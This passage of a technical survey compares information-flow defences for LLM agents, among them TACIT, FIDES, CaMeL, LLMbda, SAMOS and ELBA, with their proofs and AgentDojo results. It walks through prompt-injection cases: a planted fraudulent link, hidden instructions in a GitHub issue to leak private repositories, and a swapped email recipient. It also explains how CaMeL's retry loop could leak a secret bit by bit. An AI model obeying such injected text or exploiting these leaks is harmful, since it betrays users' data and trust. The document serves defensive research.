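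Pham, Bračevac and colleagues (2026) found in *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* that `Try` had an inaccurate type. An exception stored in a `Try` value can be thrown again later, so the value can still be used to interrupt the program, but it was typed as pure. The correct type would have to keep the capabilities that control interruptions and drop others, such as file handles. Capture sets couldn't express this because they could list individual capabilities but couldn't describe a kind of capability.

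Pham and colleagues solve this by giving each capability a classifier, a tag that belongs to a tree of categories. `body.only[Control]` selects the capabilities in `body` that can interrupt a program, and `any.except[ThreadLocal]` allows everything except capabilities tied to one thread. `Control` sits below `ThreadLocal` in the tree, so excluding `ThreadLocal` also excludes `Control`. Programmers can add categories later, and the compiler can still determine that separate branches don't overlap.

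Their examples come from general programming, but the same notation would suit agents. A library author could define a category called `Outbound` for everything that sends data off the machine, then accept agent-written functions that capture `any.except[Outbound]`. If somebody later added an email capability to that category, the same rule would exclude it.

### From submitted snippet to execution

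TACIT runs as a server for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, so existing agents such as Claude Code can use it without modification. A snippet of code goes through these stages:

1. The agent sends the snippet to the server as the argument of a tool call.
2. The server makes its library available to the snippet and checks for forbidden language features.
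3. The compiler checks types and capture sets. If it finds an error, the server returns the message and the agent can try again.
4. An interactive Scala session executes the accepted code.
5. The library carries out any file, process or network operations, with further checks on the actual values.
6. The server returns the output to the agent.

The checks in stage 5 are necessary because a program may compute a file's path while it runs. The compiler can guarantee that the program holds a file-system capability, but it can't always determine whether the path lies inside the permitted directory. The library rejects any path outside that directory.

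These checks don't confine an agent that can act without going through them. Claude Code, for instance, has its own tools for running commands and editing files, which TACIT doesn't check. The project's GitHub page, lampepfl's *TACIT*, recommends disabling them. Even then, the compiler can't check what happens inside commands that a snippet starts, such as the test script in step 3 of the example task.

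The released software also lagged behind the design. lampepfl acknowledged that the server at first searched snippets for forbidden patterns instead of using the compiler's safe mode, which is weaker because a list of patterns catches only the tricks its writers thought of. A later version of the documentation, reproduced in Glama's *TACIT*, describes a setting that turns on safe mode as well, but is inconsistent about whether the setting is on by default. *Safe Scala an introduction*, an introduction to the restricted language by the software company VirtusLab, noted that safe mode was available only in nightly builds, which are test versions of the compiler, and suggested combining the compiler's checks with a sandbox.

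### Classified values across conversation turns

Secrets can also leak through the model's conversation, because an agent with a hosted model sends whatever it reads to the model's provider. Odersky and colleagues argue that systems such as CaMeL, which label data at run time, lose the label once the text enters the conversation. TACIT is designed to keep secret text out of the conversation.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of the contract. The agent's program reads the file and passes the wrapped text to the trusted local model, which returns a wrapped summary. The program stores this in a variable called `summary` and prints it. TACIT sends printed output to two places. The user's terminal shows the real summary, but the agent receives only `Classified(****)`.

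If the user then asks how long the summary is, the agent can write `summary.map(_.length)`. The session keeps its definitions, so the variable still exists, but both its contents and the computed length are in the wrapper. The user sees the number, but the agent sees the same row of asterisks. The file capability from the earlier request has expired, so the agent would need a new one to read the contract again.

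The drawback is that the agent has to plan, and write the function for `map`, without seeing the data. It can't notice that the summary missed a penalty clause, or look for a second document because the first one mentions it.

### LACUNA and permissions by position

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by letting a running program call a model. The programmer writes `agent[T](task)` where the program needs a result of type `T`. This expression is a typed hole, a gap that only a value of type `T` can fill. When the program reaches the hole, LACUNA sends the model the task, the expected type, the surrounding code and a list of available variables. The model writes code to fill the hole, and LACUNA inserts it into the original program text and compiles the result. If the compiler finds an error, LACUNA sends the model the error message and lets it try again.

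The new code can use only what is in scope, meaning the variables and functions available at that point in the program. The scope therefore acts as the agent's set of permissions. In a block with a file handle but no network capability, the model can write code that reads the file but can't send its contents over the network. A developer can change the agent's permissions by moving the hole.

LACUNA accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the model writes code that subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the program expects a number. The compiler rejects the code, so the balance stays at 100. A language that detected the error only when that line ran would already have subtracted the money. Zhao and colleagues also tested the system, without involving a model, on about 400 cases of valid and invalid code, and it handled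 all of them correctly.

For secret data, a program can put a hole inside the function it passes to `map` and assign it to a trusted local model. The hosted model plans the overall task without access to the contract. The local model reads the contract and writes code to suit it, which the compiler also requires to be pure. But LACUNA doesn't require safe mode. Without it, the model's code can use reflection or start an outside program, and Zhao and colleagues advise treating such code as untrusted.

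The approach also depends on how well the model writes Scala. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, LACUNA solved 76.0% of 392 simulated customer-service tasks, compared with 90.0% for ordinary tool calls. Zhao and colleagues describe the two results as on par, which seems generous. With the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the compiler rejected 89% of the code for one group of tasks, which kept that code from doing harm but also from doing any of the work.

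### Injected text can still choose among permitted actions

Odersky and colleagues argue that a harmful prompt injection must either send private data somewhere it shouldn't go or trigger an action outside the agent's permissions, but many harmful injections do neither. Suppose the web page in the example task tells the agent to include a link to a fraudulent site in its notice, and the agent posts the notice to the channel. The compiler accepts the program because the notice contains no secrets and the agent has permission to post.

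TACIT's types record which data is secret but not which data came from an untrusted source, so they protect secrecy much more directly than what Biba calls integrity. According to the documentation reproduced by Glama, the `Classified` wrapper "protects confidentiality, not integrity". An agent can wrap any text and write it to a secret file, including the file that controls who may log in to the machine. The administrator can block such writes with a separate setting.

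The wrapper can also keep untrusted text away from the agent's main model. In the AgentDojo version, Odersky and colleagues wrap web pages, emails and reviews as `Classified` values, so the main model doesn't read any instructions a stranger has put in them. This should make the agent much harder to redirect, but it also stops the agent from using that content to plan its next step.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that LACUNA also cannot block an attacker who persuades the model to misuse a permission the task requires. In their tests on AgentDojo, only 7 of 949 attacks succeeded when the agent used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 1 of 949 when it used o4-mini. Developers can reduce the risk by giving each hole as few capabilities as possible, but the compiler doesn't work out which ones the task needs.

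### What the proofs cover

VirtusLab describes any program that passes the safe-mode compiler as "guaranteed to execute safely". Odersky and colleagues write that the absence of capabilities in pure functions guarantees noninterference. The argument is persuasive, but the published proofs don't establish guarantees this strong.

*What's in the Box* (2025), an earlier paper from the same research group, proves that correctly typed programs in System Capless, a small mathematical language that represents the core of capture checking, stay correctly typed as they run and never get stuck partway. It also proves scope safety, which rules out programs like the `readLater` example. Lean 4, a proof-checking program, verified all the proofs. These proofs are about the type rules. Odersky and colleagues leave a semantic proof for later, which would connect safe mode's types to what programs actually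 do, and so show that safe mode delivers capability safety and local purity.

Xu and colleagues supplied part of that connection in July 2026. They interpreted a capture set as a limit on which memory locations code may read, change or use up, and proved in Lean 4 that correctly typed programs in their core language stay within those limits. Their system also distinguishes reading from writing, so a type can show that a function may read data but not alter it. This is the closest result so far to a proof of local purity. But their core language leaves out classes and exceptions. TACIT needs both, because `Classified` is a class and exceptions are the side effect that safe mode does not track.

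Pham and colleagues' work on classifiers, also from July 2026, covers some of what was missing. Their mathematical language includes a way to intercept exceptions, and they verified in Lean 4 that its programs have only the effects their types allow. Neither proof covers all of safe mode, which includes the permitted parts of the standard library and the modules that programmers have marked `@assumeSafe`. The proofs also don't rule out errors in the Scala compiler or TACIT's library. Krohn and Tromer's proof for Flume had a similar limit.

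## The case for labels on values and tool calls at run time

A compiler can distinguish the notice from the summary, but TACIT requires the agent to write Scala and to plan how to use text it can't see. A third group of systems attaches labels to data while the agent works and checks them against a policy before each tool call. These systems don't require changes to the kernel or advance proofs about the agent's actions.

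Run-time checks on values and tool calls can use categories that matter to the user, such as the recipient of an email, and labels that weren't known before the program ran. Stefan, Russo and colleagues (2012), in *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions*, argued that static checking works badly when new users and new kinds of data appear while a program runs. Agents encounter both all the time. For instance, the people allowed to read an email might be its sender and recipients, and the agent learns who they are only when it fetches the email.

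### FIDES keeps restricted data out of the conversation

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a design from Microsoft. Each label records whether data is trusted and who may read it. The join of two labels keeps only the readers that both allow. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both.

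The simplest way to use such labels is to keep one for the model's context, which is all the text it reads at each step. Every new message raises the context's label, and every tool call the model requests inherits it. This has the same drawback as a label on a process, because the software refuses to post the notice once the contract enters the context.

FIDES avoids the problem by hiding data. When a tool returns something with a more restrictive label than the context's, the planner (the software that runs the agent's loop) stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can use that name in later tool calls, and the planner fills in the contents just before each call. The model can also send a variable to a second, isolated model that has no tools. The example task, leaving out the test script, might go like this:

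1. `read_file("contract.txt")` returns confidential, trusted text, which the planner stores as `#file_0`.
2. `fetch("https://example.com/news")` returns public, untrusted text, which becomes `#page_0`.
3. `query_llm("Summarise this contract", #file_0)` puts a confidential summary in `#answer_0`.
4. `write_file("summary.txt", #answer_0)` saves it.
5. `query_llm("Write a notice about this", #page_0)` puts a public, untrusted notice in `#answer_1`.
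6. `post("public-channel", #answer_1)` posts the notice.

The context still contains only the user's request and some variable names, so its label hasn't changed. Before step 6, FIDES can check two policies. The first requires a trusted context for any action with consequences, and can also require particular arguments, such as the recipient, to be trusted. The second requires every recipient to be a permitted reader of the data. The notice passes both. If the model tried to post `#answer_0` instead, the second policy would block it.

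The protection depends heavily on how an administrator combines the two policies. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) build on FIDES and let a tool send data out if either policy is satisfied, reasoning that a decision made in a trusted context reflects what the user wants. This is a sensible defence against prompt injection, but not against mistakes. A model that mixed up its variable names could still post the summary of the contract, because no untrusted text had influenced its decision.

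Hiding also makes some tasks impossible. If a user asks the agent to do everything due today on a to-do list, the model has to know what the list contains. FIDES lets the model inspect a variable, but the context then takes on the variable's label, which restricts later calls. (It can also reveal a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no, at a lower cost.)

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES, an agent that hides data in variables, on the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model that is now old. With policy checks on, no attack that violated the policies succeeded, whether or not the agent hid data. Hiding data did help the agent complete more of the Slack tasks, which involve a workplace messaging service, under these checks. Turning the checks on reduced completion from 93.3% to 20.0% for a basic agent with one context label, and from 63.8% to 47.6% for FIDES. On the travel tasks,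 however, the basic agent completed 73.0% with checks on and FIDES completed 41.0%, because the policies allowed many of the necessary tools and GPT-4o often handled variables badly.

FIDES had some help in these tests because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo targeted it, which nobody could do for attacks that haven't happened yet. They also hid only untrusted data, so the tests provide little evidence about hiding confidential data such as the contract.

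FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. It covers data that the agent copies but not Denning's implicit flows. For example, an agent that had read the contract could choose between two public notices based on whether the contract has a penalty clause, and the second policy would accept either notice. Costa and colleagues considered full noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially ban public actions after any confidential read.

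### CaMeL fixes the plan first

FIDES gets its isolated model from the Dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes a weakness that Google DeepMind researchers found in his pattern. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The main model never reads the notes, so an attacker can't use them to change its plan. But the isolated model reads them, and planted text could make it return the attacker's address. The agent would then follow the original plan but send the document to the attacker.

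CaMeL, the DeepMind researchers' answer, has the main model write the whole plan as code before the agent reads any outside data. The code is in a restricted version of Python, and for the example task it might include these lines:

```
contract = read_file("contract.txt")
page = fetch("https://example.com/news")
summary = ask_isolated_model("Summarise this", contract)
notice = ask_isolated_model("Write a notice about this", page)
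write_file("summary.txt", summary)
post("public-channel", notice)
```

A custom interpreter runs the code and tracks which values each variable came from. It records that `summary` depends on `contract` and that `notice` depends only on `page`. CaMeL calls these records capabilities, but they are labels, since they describe where data came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy written for that tool. In Bob's case, the policy for sending email could require a trusted recipient. An address taken from the meeting notes would fail that test, and CaMeL would ask the user.

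The separate policies make CaMeL flexible, but someone has to write them. Girrens and Wang (2026) point out in *SPA* that CaMeL's guarantees depend on every tool's policy being correct and complete, whereas a lattice-based system applies one rule everywhere. CaMeL's developers also acknowledge that policies take work to maintain and that users may approve requests without reading them.

A fixed plan is a more basic limitation. The code can contain conditions and loops, but the main model can't revise the plan after seeing a result. FIDES at least lets the model choose to inspect data and accept tighter restrictions afterwards.

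Girrens and Wang's own system, SPA, also has the model write a complete plan first, but it checks the labels through the whole plan before running any of it. On AgentDojo, turning on these checks reduced successful attacks to zero, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. Most of the lost tasks involved using outside data in an action that required trusted data. Many ordinary requests do this, such as paying the amount on an invoice.

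### A proof for agents that write their own code

CaMeL's interpreter can also miss data flows. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that it has the weakness Sabelfeld and Myers illustrated with odd and even numbers. CaMeL raises a variable's label only when the program changes the variable, so it misses the information revealed when the variable stays unchanged.

CaMeL has a second leak in the ordinary Python loop that restarts it after an error. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, and the loop doesn't track that dependence. A program could therefore use repeated attempts to extract a whole secret, one bit at a time. CaMeL trusts the main model, which writes the plan without reading outside data, so an attacker would struggle to make the model write such a program. The leaks matter more if the model might be hostile.

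Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, to rule out this kind of error. Every value has a label, as does the model's conversation. The interpreter blocks implicit flows by stopping a program if a secret condition determines whether the program sends a message to a public conversation.

They proved a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including agents that generate and run new code. Because models answer partly at random, the theorem compares probabilities. Take two runs whose inputs differ only in data that an observer may not see. Let μ and ν be the probability distributions of what the observer sees, and let p and q be the probabilities that each run fails to finish. Then

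Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (p + q) / 2,

where Δ is the statistical distance between the distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If both runs always finish, the observer sees exactly the same distribution and learns nothing. A program can still leak a little by sometimes failing to finish.

The proof checker Lean verified the theorem, and the same Lean code contains the interpreter that calls the model, so the proof is linked much more closely to the software than in Flume or TACIT. But the theorem assumes that all the tools and data are inside the language, so the tests used a simulated bank and file system. The theorem also doesn't guarantee integrity when a program endorses untrusted data, and Garby and colleagues' agent could write such endorsements into its own plans. With GPT-5.2 and no attacks, the agent completed 75% of AgentDojo's banking tasks, while CaMeL completed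 66.7% with its policies off and 37.5% with them on. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks on the agent succeeded, both after it had endorsed a file containing false payment instructions.

### SAMOS labels tools instead of data

These designs all change how the agent plans or stores data. A less disruptive option is a gateway, a program that every call from the agent to a tool passes through. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes SAMOS, a gateway for tools that use the Model Context Protocol. The user points the agent's configuration file at the gateway instead of the tools, and neither the model nor the planner has to change.

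The gateway labels tools because labelling every piece of data is a lot of work. A developer or administrator marks each tool's sources and destinations as high or low in confidentiality. Optional entries can limit the tool's access to the network, files and other programs. SAMOS keeps one confidentiality level for each session and updates it as the agent calls tools.

Ntousakis tested the design on a known attack against a popular set of GitHub tools. A user asks an agent to deal with the issues in a public code repository. In one issue, an attacker has written instructions for the agent to read the user's other repositories and describe them in a public file. Under SAMOS, reading the public issue gives the session a low level. When the agent then tries to open a private repository, the gateway detects a conflict and blocks the attempt.

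This stops the attack by blocking the read, whereas Bell and LaPadula's rules would allow the read and block only the later write to the public file. In the contract task, an agent that fetched the web page first could therefore lose access to the contract, even if it only needed to write a private memo comparing the two. Ntousakis suggests using a separate agent and session when a task needs both levels, which again splits the work into crude compartments.

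Labels on tools also work poorly when one tool handles several kinds of data. A tool that can open both the contract and a public file has no single correct level. Its developer could make it report a level with each result or split it into two tools, but both options are less convenient. SAMOS assumes that the tools are trustworthy and the hand-written labels are correct. A test against one known attack can't show how often those assumptions would fail.

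### LIO uses one label for everything in scope

Programming languages can have equally coarse labels. Stefan and colleagues designed LIO, a Haskell library modelled partly on Asbestos and HiStar. LIO keeps a single floating label for a running computation, called the current label, and a HiStar-style clearance limits how far that label can rise.

In LIO, the current label protects every ordinary variable in scope. *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* (2015) contrasts this coarse approach with most language-level systems, which label every value separately. A check in the language is therefore not necessarily precise. If an agent reads the contract directly in an LIO program, LIO refuses the notice for the same reason as Flume, even if the program's text shows that the notice never uses the contract.

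LIO can separate the two. A `Labeled` value keeps its own label, and a program can pass it around without opening it. `toLabeled` runs part of a program in isolation. The current label can rise inside that part but returns to its old value afterwards, and the result comes back as a `Labeled` value. The programmer must give the result's label in advance, and the isolated part may not read anything above that label.

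### ELBA puts the agent inside the language

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses LIO to control agents. In its system, ELBA, the developer's software and the agent's code are both written in Haskell, and the same rules apply to both. The developer calls the function `agent` with a prompt, a list of permitted functions and the required result type. The model writes a program, and ELBA runs the program only if it has that type.

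Haskell's types show which side effects a program may have. If the developer asks for an `Int`, a whole number, the program can only calculate. A user might tell the model behind a public calculator to delete all the files on the server and then compute the factorial of 5. The model might write that program, but it wouldn't compile, because deleting files requires a different type.

Most agents need some side effects, so developers can define types that allow only certain ones. One of Zhou and colleagues' agents compiles bibliographies and can add only entries that it has fetched from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. In 100 tasks, none of its 925 citations were false, whereas an ordinary agent with web search produced 19 false citations out of 1,002.

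For information-flow control, the type checker makes the agent use LIO's operations, and LIO tracks the labels while the program runs. An ELBA program can therefore compile and still stop halfway because of a forbidden flow. By contrast, if a program contained code to send the contract out of its wrapper, TACIT's compiler would reject the program before any of it ran. The benefit of checking at run time is that ELBA's agents can start further agents that read data and decide what to do next.

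To keep the contract separate from the notice, an agent might write something like this:

```
summary <- toLabeled confidential (do
  text <- readContract
  agent defs ("Summarise this: " ++ text))
savePrivate summary
```

The inner agent reads the contract, and its label rises. The outer agent receives a `Labeled` summary, which it can save but not read, so its label stays low and it can go on to the notice. This works much like FIDES's isolated model, except that the inner agent can keep its tools. LIO checks the inner agent's label whenever it tries to use them.

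### ELBA's worst-case test

Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA with four models on AgentDojo's Slack suite, which pairs 21 user tasks with 5 attacks, for 105 combinations. In the standard tests, every model resisted all 105 attacks in each of three styles, even with the policies off. These tests therefore could not show whether the policies had any effect.

They then modified ELBA to make its agents obey the attacker. Agents in ELBA read outside data by passing it to another agent along with a task. Whenever that data contained the marker that AgentDojo uses for its planted instructions, the modified system removed the real task and left only the data, so the receiving agent had only the attacker's instructions to follow. Seven runs of the 105 combinations gave 735 attempted injections per model with policies on, and another 735 with them off.

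| Model | Injections resisted, policies off | Injections resisted, policies on | Tasks completed, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT 5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

Between 16% and 42% of the injections succeeded with policies off, depending on the model, and none succeeded with policies on. AgentDojo scored 29 of the 2,940 runs as successful attacks, but Zhou and colleagues checked them by hand and found that the agent had only visited a fixed web address, which their policies allow.

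This is good evidence that the policies work even when the model follows the attacker's instructions completely. But the five attacks may not be the strongest possible, because their goals were fixed, and an attacker who knew the policies could look for a harmful action that they permit.

Each model completed between 33% and 44% fewer tasks, mainly because of a low-watermark policy, an idea that goes back to Biba. Whenever an agent reads untrusted data, its privileges fall to those of the data's source. Suppose a web page lists new members of a team and the user asks the agent to invite them to a channel. Once the agent reads the names, it has only the privileges of whoever wrote the page, so it can't invite anyone. An attacker's page that tells the agent to add a stranger produces the same flow of data, so the policy can't allow one and block the other.

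When the software refuses an action, it can ask the user for approval instead of ending the task. Kolluri and colleagues argue that tests which count every refused task as a failure are unfair to these systems, since many ordinary agents already ask before any important action. They found that even basic labels could reduce approvals on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks. Their improved version of FIDES, which tells the model about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them, reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with the original.

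### How ELBA compares with CaMeL

Zhou and colleagues also ran CaMeL on the standard Slack tests. With policies on and no attack, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks, depending on the model, and CaMeL completed 4 to 6. Under the standard attacks, ELBA completed 40 to 52 out of 105 and CaMeL completed 22 to 30. With policies off and no attack, the systems were much closer, with ELBA completing 14 to 18 tasks and CaMeL 13 to 17.

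The result without attacks is uncertain because 21 tasks is a small sample. For one model, the 95% confidence interval for ELBA's advantage ran from −7.4 to +34.1 percentage points. The intervals under attack were entirely above zero, but all the tests came from one suite. The systems also enforced different policies, so some of the gap may come from the policies rather than the designs.

The comparison also doesn't show that ELBA is more secure than CaMeL. Both systems resisted every standard attack, and Zhou and colleagues didn't run the worst-case test on CaMeL. They accept that CaMeL's fixed plan would also prevent injected text from choosing tool calls. ELBA's advantage is that its agents can respond to what they read, but this requires extra model calls, which made ELBA take about three times as long as CaMeL.

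## How much data one label has to cover

Flume, FIDES and ELBA would all block an agent from posting a sentence of the contract, but they can treat the notice differently because they attach labels to different things. Flume labels a whole process, LIO labels a running computation, and FIDES labels single messages and variables. Other systems label the items that an agent stores between sessions. When one label covers more data, the secret's restrictions also apply to a larger amount of harmless data.

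### The example task under three arrangements

The table below gives the secrecy labels after each step of the example task under three arrangements. In the first, one process does everything. In the second, two processes have separate model conversations: process A handles the contract and the private file, and process B handles the web page, the test script and the channel. In the third, a single program keeps the contract in a wrapper, as TACIT, FIDES and LIO's `Labeled` values do in different ways.

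| Step | One process | Two processes | Wrapped values in one program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the contract | Process: confidential | A: confidential; B: public | Program: public; contract: confidential |
| 2. Read the web page | Process: confidential | A: confidential; B: public | Program: public; page: public |
| 3. Run the test script | Process and script: confidential | A: confidential; B and script: public | Program: public; script's output: public |
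| 4. Write the summary | File: confidential | A writes it; file: confidential | Summary and file: confidential |
| 5. Post the notice | Kernel refuses | B posts it; notice: public | Program posts it; notice: public |

The single process could keep the right to post by doing step 5 before step 1, but only if somebody knows the whole task in advance.

With two processes, somebody has to divide the job between them before it starts. Process B can pass the web page to process A, but A can't send anything back.

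Wrapped values give the same result without a second process, as long as the program never opens the wrapper outside a protected block. For the label on the script's output to be correct, the script must also not open the contract file itself, and a check on values cannot verify that. A kernel that labelled this program as an ordinary process would still block the notice.

### When the planning model has to read the contract

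The wrapper works because the model that plans the task doesn't need to read the contract. But if the user wants the agent to carry out several checks listed in the contract before it writes the summary, the planning model has to read the contract to find out which tools it needs.

A single labelled process can run the checks as long as their results stay private, but it can't post the notice. With two processes, A can read the contract, run the checks and write the summary while B posts the notice. The only loss to the user is that the notice can't use anything A has learned.

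In FIDES, the planning model can inspect the contract's variable, but any notice it then writes is confidential. If the isolated model wrote a notice earlier and the planning model stored it as a public variable, the planning model can still post that notice, although the decision to post it could reveal something about the contract. In ELBA, an inner agent can read the contract and run the checks with its own tools, and the outer agent can still write the notice. This is much like using two processes, but inside one program.

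TACIT allows the least here. Its wrapper's `reveal` method returns the plain text, but only to code with a special access capability, which Odersky and colleagues withhold from the agent. A trusted local model can read the contract inside `map`. The `aggregate` method puts two wrapped values into one wrapped pair, so the local model could also compare the contract with a second secret document. But code inside `map` must be pure, so it can't run a check that needs a tool. A person with the access capability could read the contract and tell the agent which checks to run, but that would release part of the contract to the agent's model.

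Under all of these designs, a newly written notice can be sent only if the model that wrote it did not have the contract in its context. The most important design choice for an agent is therefore how to divide the model's context, which designers can do with processes or with values.

### Coarse labels can imitate fine ones

Rajani and Garg (2018), in *Types for Information Flow Control*, proved that labelling each value and labelling a whole computation can be equally expressive when a compiler checks the labels. Researchers had long assumed that labelling each value was more precise. Rajani and Garg took one type system of each kind and gave rules that rewrite any program either system accepts, piece by piece, into a program with the same meaning that the other accepts.

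In *From Fine- to Coarse-Grained Dynamic Information Flow Control and Back* (2022), Vassena, Russo and colleagues did the same for labels checked at run time, extending a result they published in 2019. They verified their proofs with Agda, a proof-checking language.

A short program illustrates the idea. Let `shorten` be an ordinary function that keeps the first hundred words of a text:

```
summary = shorten(contract)
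notice  = shorten(page)
save(summary)
post(notice)
```

If every value has its own label, `summary` is confidential, `notice` is public, and both of the last two lines succeed. A direct version for a system with one floating label fails:

```
c <- unlabel contract      -- current label is now confidential
p <- unlabel page          -- current label stays confidential
save (shorten c)
post (shorten p)           -- refused
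```

The translation gives each calculation its own block:

```
summary <- toLabeled (do
  c <- unlabel contract
  return (shorten c))
notice <- toLabeled (do
  p <- unlabel page
  return (shorten p))
save summary
post notice
```

The first block's result comes back in a wrapper marked confidential, and the current label returns to public. The second block never opens the contract, so its result is public and the program can post it. This version is simplified, because the full translation puts every expression, even a single variable, in a block.

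In the original LIO, the programmer must specify the result's label in advance. Vassena and colleagues instead use a version of `toLabeled` that gives the result whatever label the block has reached. That label may depend on a secret, so looking it up raises the program's current label.

A translation could preserve a program's behaviour but ruin its security, for example by marking everything public. To rule this out, both groups derived noninterference for the original language from noninterference for the target language.

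### Equal expressive power, unequal effort

The results depend on a construct such as `toLabeled` that limits how far a raised label reaches. Operating systems have rougher equivalents, and Vassena and colleagues mention Asbestos's event processes and HiStar's gates, which developers use to divide an application into compartments. They argue that their theorem confirms an old belief among operating-system researchers that smaller compartments can keep one label from covering too much. They call their translation a "naive" way of creating those compartments, which is fair, since the operating-system equivalent would be a separate process for almost every expression.

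The translation also needs a program's source code, written in a language whose operations have known labelling rules. A compiled mail program has neither. The operating system can label the program's process, but it can't give each message in the program's memory its own label. An equivalent program with finer labels could exist, but until somebody divides the mail program by hand, one label has to cover everything in the process.

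Coarse labels do save work elsewhere. According to Vassena and colleagues, developers often need only one label to protect everything in a thread, and programmers have added coarse tracking to Haskell as a library with little effort. Labeling every value in an existing language means changing most of its implementation, from the parser to the runtime. The security proofs for their fine-grained language were 43% to 74% longer than those for their coarse-grained one. Rajani and Garg therefore recommend coarse labels in general, with small blocks wherever a program needs more precision.

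That advice would suit agents reasonably well, but the theorems apply to only part of what agents do. They don't cover leaks through whether a program finishes, and Rajani and Garg left open whether their result extends to programs that deliberately release secrets. More importantly, the translation gains precision by dividing a program into smaller expressions, and a call to a language model can't be divided.

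### A model call merges the labels of its inputs

Suppose `shorten` calls a language model instead of counting words. The translated program still works, because each call receives only one document. But if a single call receives both documents, with an instruction to write only about the web page, no block can separate the two documents.

*SPA* makes the usual rule explicit. For a step that uses the values x₁ to xₙ, Girrens and Wang compute

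λ_eff = pc ⊔ λ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(xₙ),

where λ(x) is the label of x and pc is the label of whatever determined that the step should run. The isolated model's output receives λ_eff. A call that reads both the contract and the web page therefore gets the label (confidential, untrusted), whether the model quotes the contract or ignores it. Costa and colleagues follow this rule in FIDES and also include the labels of the tool descriptions that the model reads. They call the rule sound but possibly too conservative.

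A sound tracker currently has no better general rule than to give a model's output the join of the labels on everything in its context, because the model can use any part of that context without copying a word. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also notes that it is unclear which parts of a context should have separate labels. The practical options are to label whole messages or label web text by the site it came from. Finer labels on the input help a system decide what to leave out of a call, but the output still receives the join of the labels on everything that stays in.

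A kernel can give each model call its own process, a compiler can check what enters the call, and an interpreter can label the result. But none of these layers can safely give the result a less restrictive label than its inputs have without evidence about what happened inside the model.

### Tracking influence through the model

One way to get that evidence is to repeat the call with less text, as *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2025) does. As Costa and colleagues describe it, the method finds the messages that influenced a response and regenerates the response from those messages alone. The new response is about as useful as the old one but can have a less restrictive label.

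If a context holds both the contract and the web page, this method could find that the notice needs only the page, then generate the notice again without the contract. The second call never receives the contract, so the notice can't copy its text even if the guess about influence was poor. But the choice of which messages to keep depends on the full context, so it could still reveal a little about the contract.

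*GIF* (Storek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure the flow inside the model instead. It uses the model's Jacobian, a table of how quickly each output number changes when each input number changes slightly, to build a simpler mathematical channel. The capacity of that channel limits how much information the output can carry about each part of the input. A theorem connects the GIF score to the true flow caused by small changes. In one example, an address in the prompt had no effect on the output. GIF assigned it zero flow, while a method based on attention, the weights a model uses to combine parts of its input, assigned it 9%.

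This measure is much more principled than attention, but it applies only near the actual input. Noninterference compares any two contracts, including one with a penalty clause and one without, which differ by more than a small change. A numerical score also requires somebody to choose how much flow is acceptable. Whether a contract has a penalty clause is only one bit of information, but it may be the fact the user most wants to hide.

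*Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) classifies how part of a prompt can affect the model's output. Its 25 categories include no observable effect, yes-or-no decisions, numbers, rankings and summaries. Each place where a program calls a model is classified separately, so the same variable can belong to different categories in different prompts. This suits software whose developers wrote the prompts in advance, but it would be harder to apply to an agent that writes new prompts as it works. An input that seems to have no effect may also affect the output when an attacker controls it.

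*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) focuses more on reconstructing what influenced an agent's actions. Older trackers follow data through memory locations and processor registers, but a model can rewrite a stranger's text, use it to choose a tool, or reuse it in a later session. The paper's system, NeuroTaint, tries to recover these connections between outside inputs and sensitive tool calls. A survey, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), similarly concludes that harmful behaviour can come from influence as well as copied content. Such reconstructions should help investigators, but they are a weak reason to remove a restriction if they miss some influence.

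### Labels on stored memories

The same difficulty arises when an agent saves what it has learned for later sessions. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, give the example of a session with three items:

- a user's preference, which is trusted and public
- a private email, which is trusted and secret
- an extract from a web page, which is untrusted and public

If the session has one label, the session and every memory saved from it become untrusted and secret. The agent could then no longer rely on the user's own preference or mention it in public. Zou and colleagues accept that labelling the session is sound but consider it unusable, because one web page can restrict nearly everything the agent remembers.

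Their proposed system, AgentKernel, labels each memory in five steps:

1. It divides the conversation into segments with known sources.
2. It extracts possible memories.
3. For each memory, it identifies the segments that support it.
4. It searches for the least restrictive label whose sources still support the memory, within a set limit on lost usefulness.
5. It returns every such label if there are several and none is stricter than another.

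The last step matters when a memory has more than one source. Suppose a meeting's date appears in both the private email and the web page. Either source supports the date, so the memory could be labeled trusted and secret, or untrusted and public. Neither label is stricter overall, because the first restricts where the date may go and the second restricts what it may influence.

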